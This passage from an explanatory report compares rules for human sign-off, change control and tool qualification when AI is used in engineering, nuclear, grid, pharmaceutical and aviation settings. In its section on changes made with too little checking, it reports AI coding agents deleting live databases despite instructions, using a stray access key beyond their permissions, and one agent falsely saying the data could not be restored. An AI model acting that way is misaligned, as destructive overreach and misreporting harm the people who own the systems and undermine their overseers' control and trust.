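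The opinion is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition. The software drafted both documents before the engineer worked on them, yet the board accepted the one that the engineer had checked thoroughly. The board's comparison of AI with an intern partly explains this. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets the constraints, challenges the proposed solution and accepts it only after understanding it, so the engineer is involved from the start. This is a sensible way to work, but it makes deciding harder to distinguish from reviewing. If a model picks a pipe diameter and the engineer finds no reason to change it, it is unclear whether the model or the engineer made the engineering decision.

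In discussing disclosure, the board treated the AI's contribution as large enough to warrant telling the client, but concluded that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it.

NSPE's opinions guide the profession but are not law, whereas state licensing boards have legal power. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) sets a stricter test in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI must control all the data that goes in and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers should also avoid using AI on projects they are not already competent to do, and should keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. The guidelines interpret a binding state rule on responsible charge. According to the state's transportation department (NCDOT,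 2026), the board can restrict the practice of engineers it disciplines, require them to get more education or make them retake an examination.

The requirement to reproduce the output is easy to apply to a calculation, which the engineer can repeat with ordinary software, but harder to apply to a search. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 pages of design documents and reports that two of the documents contradict each other. The engineer can confirm this in minutes by reading both. But if the model reports that it found no other contradictions, the engineer can reproduce that result only by reading all 10,000 pages. Htin describes a more extreme version in medicine, where a hospital buys an AI system because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, and then asks doctors to verify what it finds. A strict reading of North Carolina's test would rule out relying on AI for the searches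 where it could save the most work.

The requirement for responsible charge also does not cover every engineer. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so an aircraft manufacturer's staff usually need no seal. The FAA's delegation rules determine what they may approve.

### Releasing medicines

EU medicines law requires a human decision before a manufacturer releases any batch of medicine. A Qualified Person, a named specialist with legally defined training and experience, must certify that the manufacturer made and tested the batch in line with the law and the marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person relies on records, colleagues and the company's quality system rather than repeating the tests. Other people may do much of the preparation, but they cannot certify the batch.

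A certificate of this kind depends on accurate records, and European regulators have been working on how far AI may help produce them. In July 2025 they published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. The draft text from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only static models, which do not keep learning once in use. Digital Journal adds that the models must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.

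According to BioProcess Online (2025), the draft states that companies should not use language models, or models that keep learning, in critical applications. They could use a language model for less critical tasks if a person stayed involved.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, explains why language models fit the draft badly. A manufacturer would have to prove that its test data were independent of the training data, but it does not know what data the language model's developer used for training. The manufacturer would also need explanations of the model's output and reliable confidence scores. But a language model's explanation may be a rationalisation, and the probabilities it computes do not measure whether a statement is true.

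The ban may not last. According to notes of a February 2026 meeting published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), drug companies want regulators to allow language models even in critical applications, under a strong risk-based framework. EMA says the public consultation on the draft also suggested support for possibly allowing them, and it held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather more evidence. IntuitionLabs (2026) reported in August that no final version had replaced the draft. The regulators' minutes from June, also published by EMA, give early 2027 as the planned date for the final version.

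Even the final annex will be guidance, and the binding duties are in EU legislation. Until the annex takes effect, manufacturers have to apply the existing rules for computerised systems. Regulators can already act against bad uses of AI under existing rules. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, notes that a US Food and Drug Administration warning letter in April 2026 included a separate heading, "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

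If regulators drop the ban, more will depend on the Qualified Person and the reviewers who prepare the records. The law would still require a human decision on every batch, but the person making it might have no practical way to tell that a model had misread a test result.

### Advice to engineers in aviation and space

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority lets some organisations approve aircraft designs on its behalf. *AI Considerations* (Ray, 2026), a presentation for these organisations, sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to the person. When AI is a tool, it carries out specific commands and the engineer does all the thinking. When it is an assistant, it offers options or analysis, which the engineer verifies before deciding. When it is a collaborator, it does some of the reasoning and the engineer adjudicates. In the category that leaves the least to the person, AI decides or acts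 by itself while a person oversees it.

Ray suggests that organisations record who ran a model, when, for what purpose and in which version, along with the human review and sign-off of its output. These records would be useful because much AI use is informal. Ray cites a 2024 figure from the consultancy PwC that about 67% of engineers use AI informally in design or analysis. Ray also wants organisations to validate a model again if it changes, and qualified people to verify designs independently. To guard against automation bias, Ray proposes a second, independent model check alongside human sign-off.

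These are suggestions for meeting existing obligations and don't create new ones. Overall, Ray advises organisations to treat AI as another design tool within their existing systems for assuring designs. This works well for AI that carries out commands, but is less convincing for AI that reasons or decides, because on Ray's own scale the engineer does less as the AI does more.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, part of the agency's software handbook, is mainly about AI inside NASA's systems. It recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and controls on the risks. According to the handbook, there is not yet a provable way to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles, so human oversight and independent verification should continue. A project must justify using AI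 and make clear whether anything else will check the AI's actions.

NASA recommends that projects measure whether oversight is working, for example by recording how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task. In this respect, its recommendations are more practical than Article 14. If a reviewer approves 500 recommendations in a row at ten seconds each, the AI may have made no mistakes, but a manager would have good reason to check.

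The handbook also encourages engineers to use AI tools to look for software defects and gaps in testing, as long as assurance staff validate the tools and their results. NASA is thus much more willing to let AI help people check a safety-critical system than to let AI run one.

### AI developers' terms

AI developers also set conditions in the usage policies that their customers accept. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, which came closest to a rule for safety work, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Those areas included critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

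Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions that affect consumers in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance. The policy did not list engineering or infrastructure among these fields, although it separately banned using Anthropic's models to disrupt power grids, water treatment and other critical infrastructure. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm individual rights. Its examples included employment, housing and healthcare, but not engineering.

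These policies are contract terms that the companies can change at any time. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but it will rarely know whether anyone reviewed a model's output before a utility acted on it. OpenAI's rule also did not specify what a review had to involve, so a glance by an unqualified employee might have satisfied it.

### The rules compared

When an engineer uses a language model to draft a safety case, the binding rules are mostly old ones about who may sign. The AI Act's oversight duty is aimed at AI that operates equipment, and most guidance on AI as an engineering aid is voluntary.

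| Rule | What it reserves for a person | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, critical infrastructure | Oversight and the power to override, but no approval of each decision | Law, applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, products such as medical devices | The same | Law, applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Responsible charge in North Carolina | Engineering decisions, plus the ability to reproduce AI output | Binding state rule, with AI guidelines since July 2025 |
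| NSPE opinion on AI | Engineering decisions, or close direction of the work | Professional ethics |
| Qualified Person | The decision to certify each batch | Law in force |
| Draft Annex 22 | Human involvement when language models do non-critical tasks; no language models in critical ones | Draft guidance, planned for early 2027 |
| Ray's advice in New Zealand | Recorded review and sign-off | Voluntary |
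| NASA handbook | Approval of a safety case before AI takes a safety-critical role, then oversight | Recommendation |
| OpenAI policy, October 2025 | Review of high-stakes decisions, including in critical infrastructure | Contract |
| Anthropic policy, September 2025 | Professional review in listed consumer fields, not engineering | Contract |
| Google policy, December 2024 | Supervision of decisions that could seriously harm individual rights | Contract |

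## Who may change a power plant, a grid or a network?

Most sign-off rules apply before a system goes into use. But owners keep altering power plants and grids for decades afterwards, and an alteration can be as dangerous as a bad original design. In the spring of 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor vessel from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. They sketched the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether it could withstand the forces on it. Two months later the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people.

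The original designers had done nothing wrong at that spot. The staff had replaced an arrangement that engineers had analysed with an unanalysed one. Any change can invalidate an assumption behind the original approval. Software makes this problem worse because a single upload can reach every machine of a type within minutes, whereas a fitter alters one plant at a time. A faulty update can also stop a computer from starting, which prevents it from downloading the correction.

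### The nuclear rule

An American reactor's licence relies on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. Asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about every new valve or revised procedure would take up too much of both the commission's time and that of the company running the reactor. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, therefore lets the company make many changes without asking and sets out when it must ask first.

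The company first decides whether the work it plans counts as a "change". *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online edition of the rule in the eCFR, defines a change as a modification that affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how it does it, how operators control it, or an analysis showing that it will work. Fitting an identical pump normally does not count. The company then checks whether the technical specifications would have to change. These are the operating limits and test requirements written into the licence, and only the NRC can amend them.

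If neither of these settles the matter, the company applies eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment, and so the NRC's approval, if the change would do any of the following:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report has evaluated;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
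4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses.

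The NRC (1999) added the word "minimal" when it revised the rule. Under the earlier wording, a company needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident at all, so a lot of trivial work needed approval. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses now sets approximate limits for the term. An accident may become up to 10% more frequent, and a malfunction up to twice as likely. The radiation dose from an accident may rise by up to a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25 rem, the dose may rise by 2 rem without NRC approval, as long as the total stays within any stricter value that the NRC uses for that accident.

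### Replacing an analogue controller

A hypothetical reactor has four steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water into steam that drives the turbine. Each steam generator has its own analogue controller, which opens and closes a valve to regulate the incoming feedwater. The safety analysis report assumes that one controller might fail and open its valve fully. Too much cold water would then enter that steam generator and cool the reactor, which would raise the reactor's power. The company wants to replace all four controllers with digital ones that run the same program.

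This is a change because it affects how the plant controls the feedwater. If the technical specifications do not mention these controllers, the engineers then consult the criteria.

The engineers may be able to meet the first two criteria. Digital electronics drift less than analogue ones and can detect many of their own faults, so an individual controller will probably fail less often. The engineers cannot reliably quantify the chance of a software fault, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave, so they must argue from how the program was developed. If one valve opens, the consequences are the same as before, which meets the third and fourth criteria. The report already covers overcooling by excess feedwater, so the engineers can argue that no new type of accident is possible.

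The sixth criterion is the difficult one because four copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so one unusual input could open all four valves together. Four analogue controllers seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. The report covers only a single open valve. If four open valves would cool the reactor more than anything in the report, the malfunction has a different result and the company needs an amendment, however reliable the new controllers are.

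The engineers could try to show by calculation that the plant would comfortably survive four open valves. But if they replaced the computer model in the report with a newer one that the NRC had not approved for this purpose, the change of model could itself trigger the eighth criterion.

They could instead change the design, for example by adding a simple hard-wired limiter, separate from the software, which might prevent more than one valve from opening fully. For less critical digital equipment, NRC guidance from 2018 also allows a company to argue that a shared software fault is sufficiently unlikely, based on the design's features, the quality of the development process and experience with the same equipment elsewhere.

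If the engineers conclude that no criterion applies, the company can install the controllers. It must write down its reasons and keep the record until the licence ends. It must also send the NRC a brief description and a summary of the evaluation within 24 months, so the NRC may learn of the change long after the controllers went into use.

So the rule lets the party that wants a change decide whether it needs permission. When Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, it concluded that it could approve most of the design changes itself. In January 2012, about a year after the company finished installing the new generators, a tube in one of them leaked. The manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated the speed of the steam, and tubes had vibrated against each other and worn thin. The plant never ran again. The NRC's inspector general later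 found that the agency had missed opportunities to question the company's evaluation.

### The proposed overhaul of the nuclear rule

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which includes two changes to 50.59. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes both.

The first would let companies use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could cite the estimated frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material, and the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. The assessment would be optional and supplement the existing analysis. It would help little with the digital feedwater controllers, because the phrase "more than a minimal increase" appears only in the first four criteria. A low estimated risk does not show whether a malfunction could have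 a new result.

The second change matters more for AI. A company could alter some of the analytical methods in its report without asking the NRC, if it followed an NRC-approved programme for checking models and measuring their uncertainty. As Power Magazine explains, the NRC would move from reviewing each model towards reviewing how companies establish that models are credible. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that this would allow "licensee-led evaluations". The NRC has a sensible reason for this, since companies now sometimes need an amendment just to use a better tool. But one wrong calculation can have serious consequences, as it did at San Onofre. If an approved programme were broad enough to cover machine-learned models, a plant might use one for its accident calculations before anyone at the NRC had examined it.

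None of this was law when public comments closed on 31 August. In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency aimed for the commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or perhaps early in 2027, according to Power Magazine. In late October a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, became the first major reactor rule to be made final under the president's 2025 order on nuclear licensing, according to gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. A second package of proposals, which gHale (2026) summarised in September in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, deals mainly with other matters such as earthquake design and control-room staffing. Until a final rule takes effect, plants have to use the eight existing criteria.

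### The grid standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One of these standards, CIP-010, covers changes to the computer systems that run the grid. It applies to systems that NERC classes as high or medium impact, such as those in large control centres and major substations.

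Under the version now in force, CIP-010-4, a utility records a baseline for each system, which covers its operating system or firmware, other software, open network ports and security patches. If the utility wants to install new firmware on a control-centre server, somebody must authorise this change to the baseline. Before the installation, the utility checks that the firmware came from the supplier and that nobody has tampered with it, and works out which security controls the change could affect. If the system is high impact, the utility must also test the change first, normally on a separate test system, and record how that system differs from the real one. Afterwards, it confirms that the security controls still work, and it has 30 days to update the baseline. For high-impact systems, it must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

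The standard is about security. Its tests show whether the new firmware has opened a port or disabled a password check, but firmware could pass them all and still make a circuit breaker open at the wrong moment. Other NERC standards and the utility's own engineers have to deal with that risk.

In March, FERC (2026) approved a new version along with revisions to ten related standards, and utilities must comply from 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC and NERC wanted to accommodate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that utilities may create, copy, move and delete these constantly, so a fixed baseline for each device no longer makes much sense. The law firm also warns that a configuration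 error can do more damage on shared hardware.

NERC's *CIP-010-5* therefore drops the baseline. Utilities will instead have to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of their security controls. One of the standard's examples of acceptable evidence is a record "authorizing systems to automate changes", so a utility could approve an automated system once and let it make many later changes. NERC presumably had ordinary software in mind, such as tools that distribute patches or rebuild virtual machines, but the wording does not exclude an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions.

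The other steps do not necessarily require a person either. For testing, NERC accepts logs from systems that correct deviations automatically, and for the check afterwards it accepts system-generated evidence. A utility could therefore comply without anyone looking at a particular change. This is reasonable when thousands of identical machines need the same patch, because a script is less likely to make a mistake than a tired technician. It is a much weaker arrangement for an agent that may do something different each time, because the utility can approve the agent and still know little about any one change it will make.

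### The chemical-plant rule

American plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must follow a rule known as management of change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), which could have been written for Flixborough. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA, requires these plants to have written procedures for changing chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. Before any change, the procedures must address:

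- its technical basis;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any revisions to operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorise it.

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before it restarts the process. A "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification, is exempt.

The Flixborough pipe would have failed on the first item because there were no calculations, and under the fourth, someone would have had to state how long it would be in use. Replacing an analogue controller with a digital one at a refinery would normally need the full procedure too, unless the digital one met the original specification. But OSHA does not review the change in advance, and the employer decides who may authorise it. A refinery could therefore approve on its own the kind of replacement for which a nuclear plant might need a licence amendment.

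The rule can also apply when no equipment changes. When staff at Flixborough fitted the pipe, the plant had no works engineer because the company had not replaced the one who left. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), an internal memorandum by OSHA's head of enforcement, applies the rule to changes in organisation and staffing that could affect a hazardous process. On that reading, a plant that installed an AI monitor and then halved its night shift would have to assess both changes.

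### Changing a system and operating it

Much of a power grid already runs without human action, which people who object to letting AI act on it sometimes overlook. A protective relay detects a short circuit and opens a circuit breaker, often in less than a tenth of a second, before an operator could read the alarm. When too little generation is available and the frequency falls, other relays disconnect whole districts to keep the rest of the network running. CIP-010-5 refers to equipment that can cut off 300 megawatts or more "without human operator initiation".

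Automatic generation control works more slowly. Every few seconds, a computer at the control centre calculates how far its area is from where it should be. Leaving out a small correction for meter errors, the formula is

ACE = (E − E₀) − 10B(f − f₀)

where ACE is the area control error in megawatts, E and E₀ are the actual and scheduled exports of power, and f and f₀ are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B is a negative number that expresses how strongly the area should respond to the frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Suppose that an area should export 500 megawatts at 60 hertz but exports 480 at 59.98 hertz, and that B is −100. The first part of the formula gives −20 and the second another −20, so the area is 40 megawatts short. The computer then signals its generators to produce more.

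Engineers decide in advance which generators take part, how far and how fast each may move, and what B should be. They also calculate the current at which a relay should trip. The machine then acts within those limits without anyone approving each signal. Because the limits are few and the calculation is simple, people can examine everything the machine might do before they switch it on.

Altering one of the limits counts as a change and needs its own assessment, but leaving one out of date can also be dangerous. The blackout of November 1965, which cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, began when a relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded line. The relay worked as engineers had set it, but the load on the line had grown beyond what the setting allowed for.

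This gives a workable test for AI. A program is operating the system when it picks between two groups of relay settings that engineers have already studied, but it is changing the system when it calculates new settings and loads them, even if this happens every hour and is called optimisation.

A model that keeps learning while in use changes itself as it operates, so operating it cannot be separated from changing it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that approving such a model would require someone to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases, and mostly considers models whose training ends before they go into use.

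### Changes that went out with too little checking

The best evidence of what happens when people skip these steps comes from ordinary computing, where no regulator requires them. In the largest case, which did not involve an AI agent, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to the Windows computers that ran its protection software early on 19 July 2024. The file, which described a new pattern of attack to look for, made the computers crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some American emergency call centres lost service.

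According to CrowdStrike's published analysis, the crash happened because the new type of pattern had 21 fields but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value and tests did not reveal the problem. The July file was the first to use that field. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed Windows. A separate checking program should have rejected the file, but it had been written on the assumption that all 21 values would be supplied.

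CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix computers that could no longer start, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. The company had no staged release for these files. If it had sent the file to a few thousand machines first and waited an hour, only those machines would have crashed. It did release new versions of its program gradually and let customers delay them, but it did neither for these files because it treated them as data. It has since introduced staged releases for them and given customers control over when they arrive. A nuclear engineer applying 50.59 would have given the "data" label less weight, because the rule is based on what a change affects.

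A year later, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing them. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

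Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The separation of databases was the control that had been missing. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access to change the live database. Utilities have long kept a separate test system to prevent this kind of accident.

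Amazon's case is more contested. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at its cloud-computing business had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, fix a problem in December. The agent's solution was to delete the environment it was working on and create it again, and a service customers use to examine their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error, because the engineer had broader permissions than intended and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that Kiro requires authorisation by default, and that the interruption affected one service in one part of China. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

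Amazon is right that a control was missing, since narrower permissions or a second reviewer would have prevented the outage. But that does not excuse the agent. A competent engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a fault in it, and organisations have relied on that hesitation to make up for overly broad permissions.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, and the *Financial Times* again reported an internal link to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document. Restricting AI to recommendations would not have helped, because a person made the change. The process lacked an independent check of the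 advice.

The following month, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, described losing the company's live database to a coding agent in seconds. The agent, made by Cursor and running an Anthropic model, had been doing routine work in a test environment. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at the hosting company, Railway. Deleting the volume also deleted the backups. Railway recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions. Several controls were missing: the key had far more permissions than its purpose required, Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect.

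These accounts come mostly from customers, journalists and companies with reputations to defend, and they don't show how often agents make changes without trouble. They are also all about data and websites. But a decent change procedure already contains the controls that were missing, and several of the companies added them within days or weeks. A power station operator might not get the chance to add them after a first mistake.

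### Official advice on AI in industrial control

The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in countries including Britain, Canada and Germany. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and make sure people can oversee the system and take over from it.

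The agencies describe predictive models used to look for anomalies in sensor data or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. They expect language models to be more useful further from the equipment, for example in analysing documents and records. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, because their output is unpredictable and hard to explain.

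For AI that does influence control, the guidance calls for a person to be involved in the decisions and for a way to keep the plant running safely if the AI fails or somebody switches it off. It recommends testing away from live equipment first. It also favours designs in which the plant sends data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent route back in. This last measure probably protects the plant better than any instruction to the model. If Replit's agent had worked on a copy of the data, with no connection to the original, ignoring its instructions would not have harmed the original data.

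The agencies also worry that operators will lose the skills they need to take over, and they want suppliers to disclose the AI in their products. Adelard is concerned about the ready-made software that plants buy, which it expects will increasingly contain code written by language models. A utility might therefore install AI-written changes through a routine supplier update without having decided to use AI.

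Adelard is more optimistic about the benefits. It mentions predictive maintenance, robots for cleaning up old nuclear sites, help for operators during faults, and automation of simple daily tasks. But it also says AI makes hazard analysis very hard, because nobody can fully specify what a typical model should do and the reasons for its output are obscure. It would therefore assess the whole system around the AI, including the people and the other equipment, before concentrating on the model. The plant can then use an unreliable component where something else limits the harm it can do. Operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise when the AI is going wrong, which is demanding for someone who is already running a reactor.

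The report is advice to the British regulator and does not bind plants. It notes that many proposals for AI in nuclear power concern design and maintenance work, such as preparing a change, where engineers have a better chance of verifying the output before anything depends on it.

For the four feedwater controllers, a language model could search the plant's documents for every procedure, alarm and calculation that mentions the old controllers, and draft the analysis of what replacing them would affect. Engineers can check each item it lists, but omissions are harder to find, so they should search independently for the most dangerous interactions. AI could also propose thousands of combinations of sensor faults and operating conditions to run in a simulator the plant's engineers already trust. If one combination opened all four valves, the engineers could confirm the result by running that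 case themselves. But if a learned model replaced the simulator, the company would need to justify a new method of evaluation.

AI can also usefully draft a rollback plan, which states how to restore the old arrangement, which readings should trigger a rollback, who decides and how long the restoration takes. A model can quickly produce a first version from the installation procedure, and technicians can then rehearse it on a test system while the old controllers are still available. The rehearsal would expose a false assurance like the one Replit's agent gave about its backups. Some changes, such as cutting out a pipe or draining a tank, cannot be reversed, so engineers have to rely on the analysis they did beforehand.

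## How do existing rules decide whether a software tool can be trusted?

Regulated industries already have rules about when to trust the software that engineers use to build and check safety-critical systems. These rules depend more on what engineers stop doing because they have a tool than on how good the tool is. For example, if engineers stop reading flight-control code because a program checks all 200,000 lines, a fault that the program misses may end up in the aircraft, whereas they may find it if they still read every line.

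Tool qualification is the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool for a stated use without checking its output. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes the aim from the aviation standard of the time. A qualified tool should give "confidence at least equivalent to that of the process(es) eliminated, reduced, or automated". The handbook, written under a contract with the FAA, also reproduces three questions from an FAA order:

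1. Can the tool put an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
2. Will the tool's output go without the verification that the standard prescribes?
3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate an activity that the standard requires?

A tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes. Companies have the most control over the second answer, because they can avoid qualification by verifying the tool's output. Kornecki thought this left them little reason to qualify tools that write code. The standard required verification after every step anyway, and checking the output took much less effort than qualifying the tool. Qualification was often impossible because the part of the tool that turned a design into code was a trade secret and the vendor would not release the data. Many such tools were used in certification projects without being qualified.

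Qualification also covers only the functions whose output nobody verifies, and only on a particular aircraft system. The tool must be deterministic, a condition that matters for language models. Kornecki points out that this requires only that the same input give the same output, however the tool arrives at it.

### Aviation

The current standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. Its section 12.2 determines whether a tool needs qualification and how strict the qualification must be, and a companion document, DO-330, describes the work required. EASA accepts the two together as a method of tool qualification, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* provides closely matching guidance.

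How strict the rules are depends partly on the level of the software that engineers use the tool to build or check. *DesCert* (2022) lists the levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have: catastrophic for level A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D and none for E. These ratings come from the hazard analysis. If engineers rate a hazard too low, as Boeing did with the unintended activation of MCAS, they may also assign the software too low a level and then accept weaker evidence about the tools that check it.

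The strictness also depends on what the tool does. DO-178C has three criteria for this, and together with the software level they give a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
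| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0*, the "other work" in criterion 2 can be verification the tool does not automate, or a development activity that could affect the airborne software.

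The gap between the first row and the others reflects that inserting an error is more dangerous than missing one. A tool that inserts an error creates a new fault, whereas a checking tool that misses an error does harm only if somebody has already made one and every other check misses it too.

### What DO-330 demands

The committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of tools, because software can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215: Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the committee also hoped other industries would adopt DO-330, so each industry can define its own criteria and then use the same five levels.

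At TQL-5, the user can qualify a tool without any documents from its developer. The user writes requirements for what the tool must do on the project, installs it on the computers where it will run, and tests it against those requirements. The user must also show that the requirements are complete enough for the credit the project wants to claim, keep the tool's version under control, and consider whether any known bugs matter. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018) clarifies that a TQL-5 tool needs no plans or standards of its own, only a description in the project's main certification plan.

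At TQL-1, the tool's developer has to work much as if the tool were airborne software. The developer writes plans, standards and requirements that describe every function of the tool, including functions that this user does not need. The requirements must also cover how the tool can fail and how it should respond to avoid producing wrong output. The developer then tests the tool against these requirements and analyses how much of its code the tests exercised. The tests must also exercise every function the tool uses from outside components, such as file-handling routines. The user runs their own tests as well. Pothon compares the effort with that of developing the airborne software itself.

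The tools a developer uses to build a TQL-1 tool may also need qualification. Any tool that could insert an error into the TQL-1 tool must reach TQL-1 too, but TQL-5 is enough for a tool that could only fail to detect an error.

### One project, four uses

Suppose a company is writing level A software to control an airliner's elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Its engineers draw the control logic as a block diagram, called a model, which the source code must then implement.

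The company first considers a code generator, which translates the model into source code. If nobody will review that code, criterion 1 applies and the generator needs TQL-1. In return, the engineers can skip most of the usual source code review, including checking that the code matches the detailed requirements and follows the coding standard. They still have to confirm that the generator processed every part of the model, and to analyse the finished code's running time and memory use. They may also be able to do some of the testing once, on a representative set of models, instead of repeating it for every software version.

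Qualifying the generator gives no assurance that the model is correct. If the model's diagram moves the elevators the wrong way, even a perfect generator will produce code that does the same. Engineers could use the same generator without qualifying it if they reviewed and tested all the generated code as they would handwritten code.

Next, the company considers an analyser that searches the source code for errors such as division by zero. The engineers want to use its result to drop some of the tests that feed the program abnormal values. This use falls under criterion 2, which at level A requires TQL-4. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and the company wants to remove one because it trusts another. The developer must therefore describe everything the analyser does, give some detail of its architecture and verify that it meets its requirements.

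If the vendor cannot supply this data, the company can produce it itself, or qualify the analyser at TQL-5 and keep the tests. EASA lets companies keep using a checking tool qualified under the previous standard, DO-178B, where TQL-5 is enough, but they have to qualify it again where the use requires TQL-4.

Pothon describes another route to TQL-4. The company qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and records its performance in service. If some of its other verification activities never detect an error, the company can use this record to support a case for dropping them. But a later check may find nothing because the tool has already caught everything, or because the people doing the check are not looking hard enough. The company would have to rule out the second explanation, for example by planting errors, before it could safely drop the check.

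The third tool checks whether the source code follows the company's coding standard. The engineers claim credit for that one objective and don't use the tool to justify dropping any other work, so criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough, even at level A.

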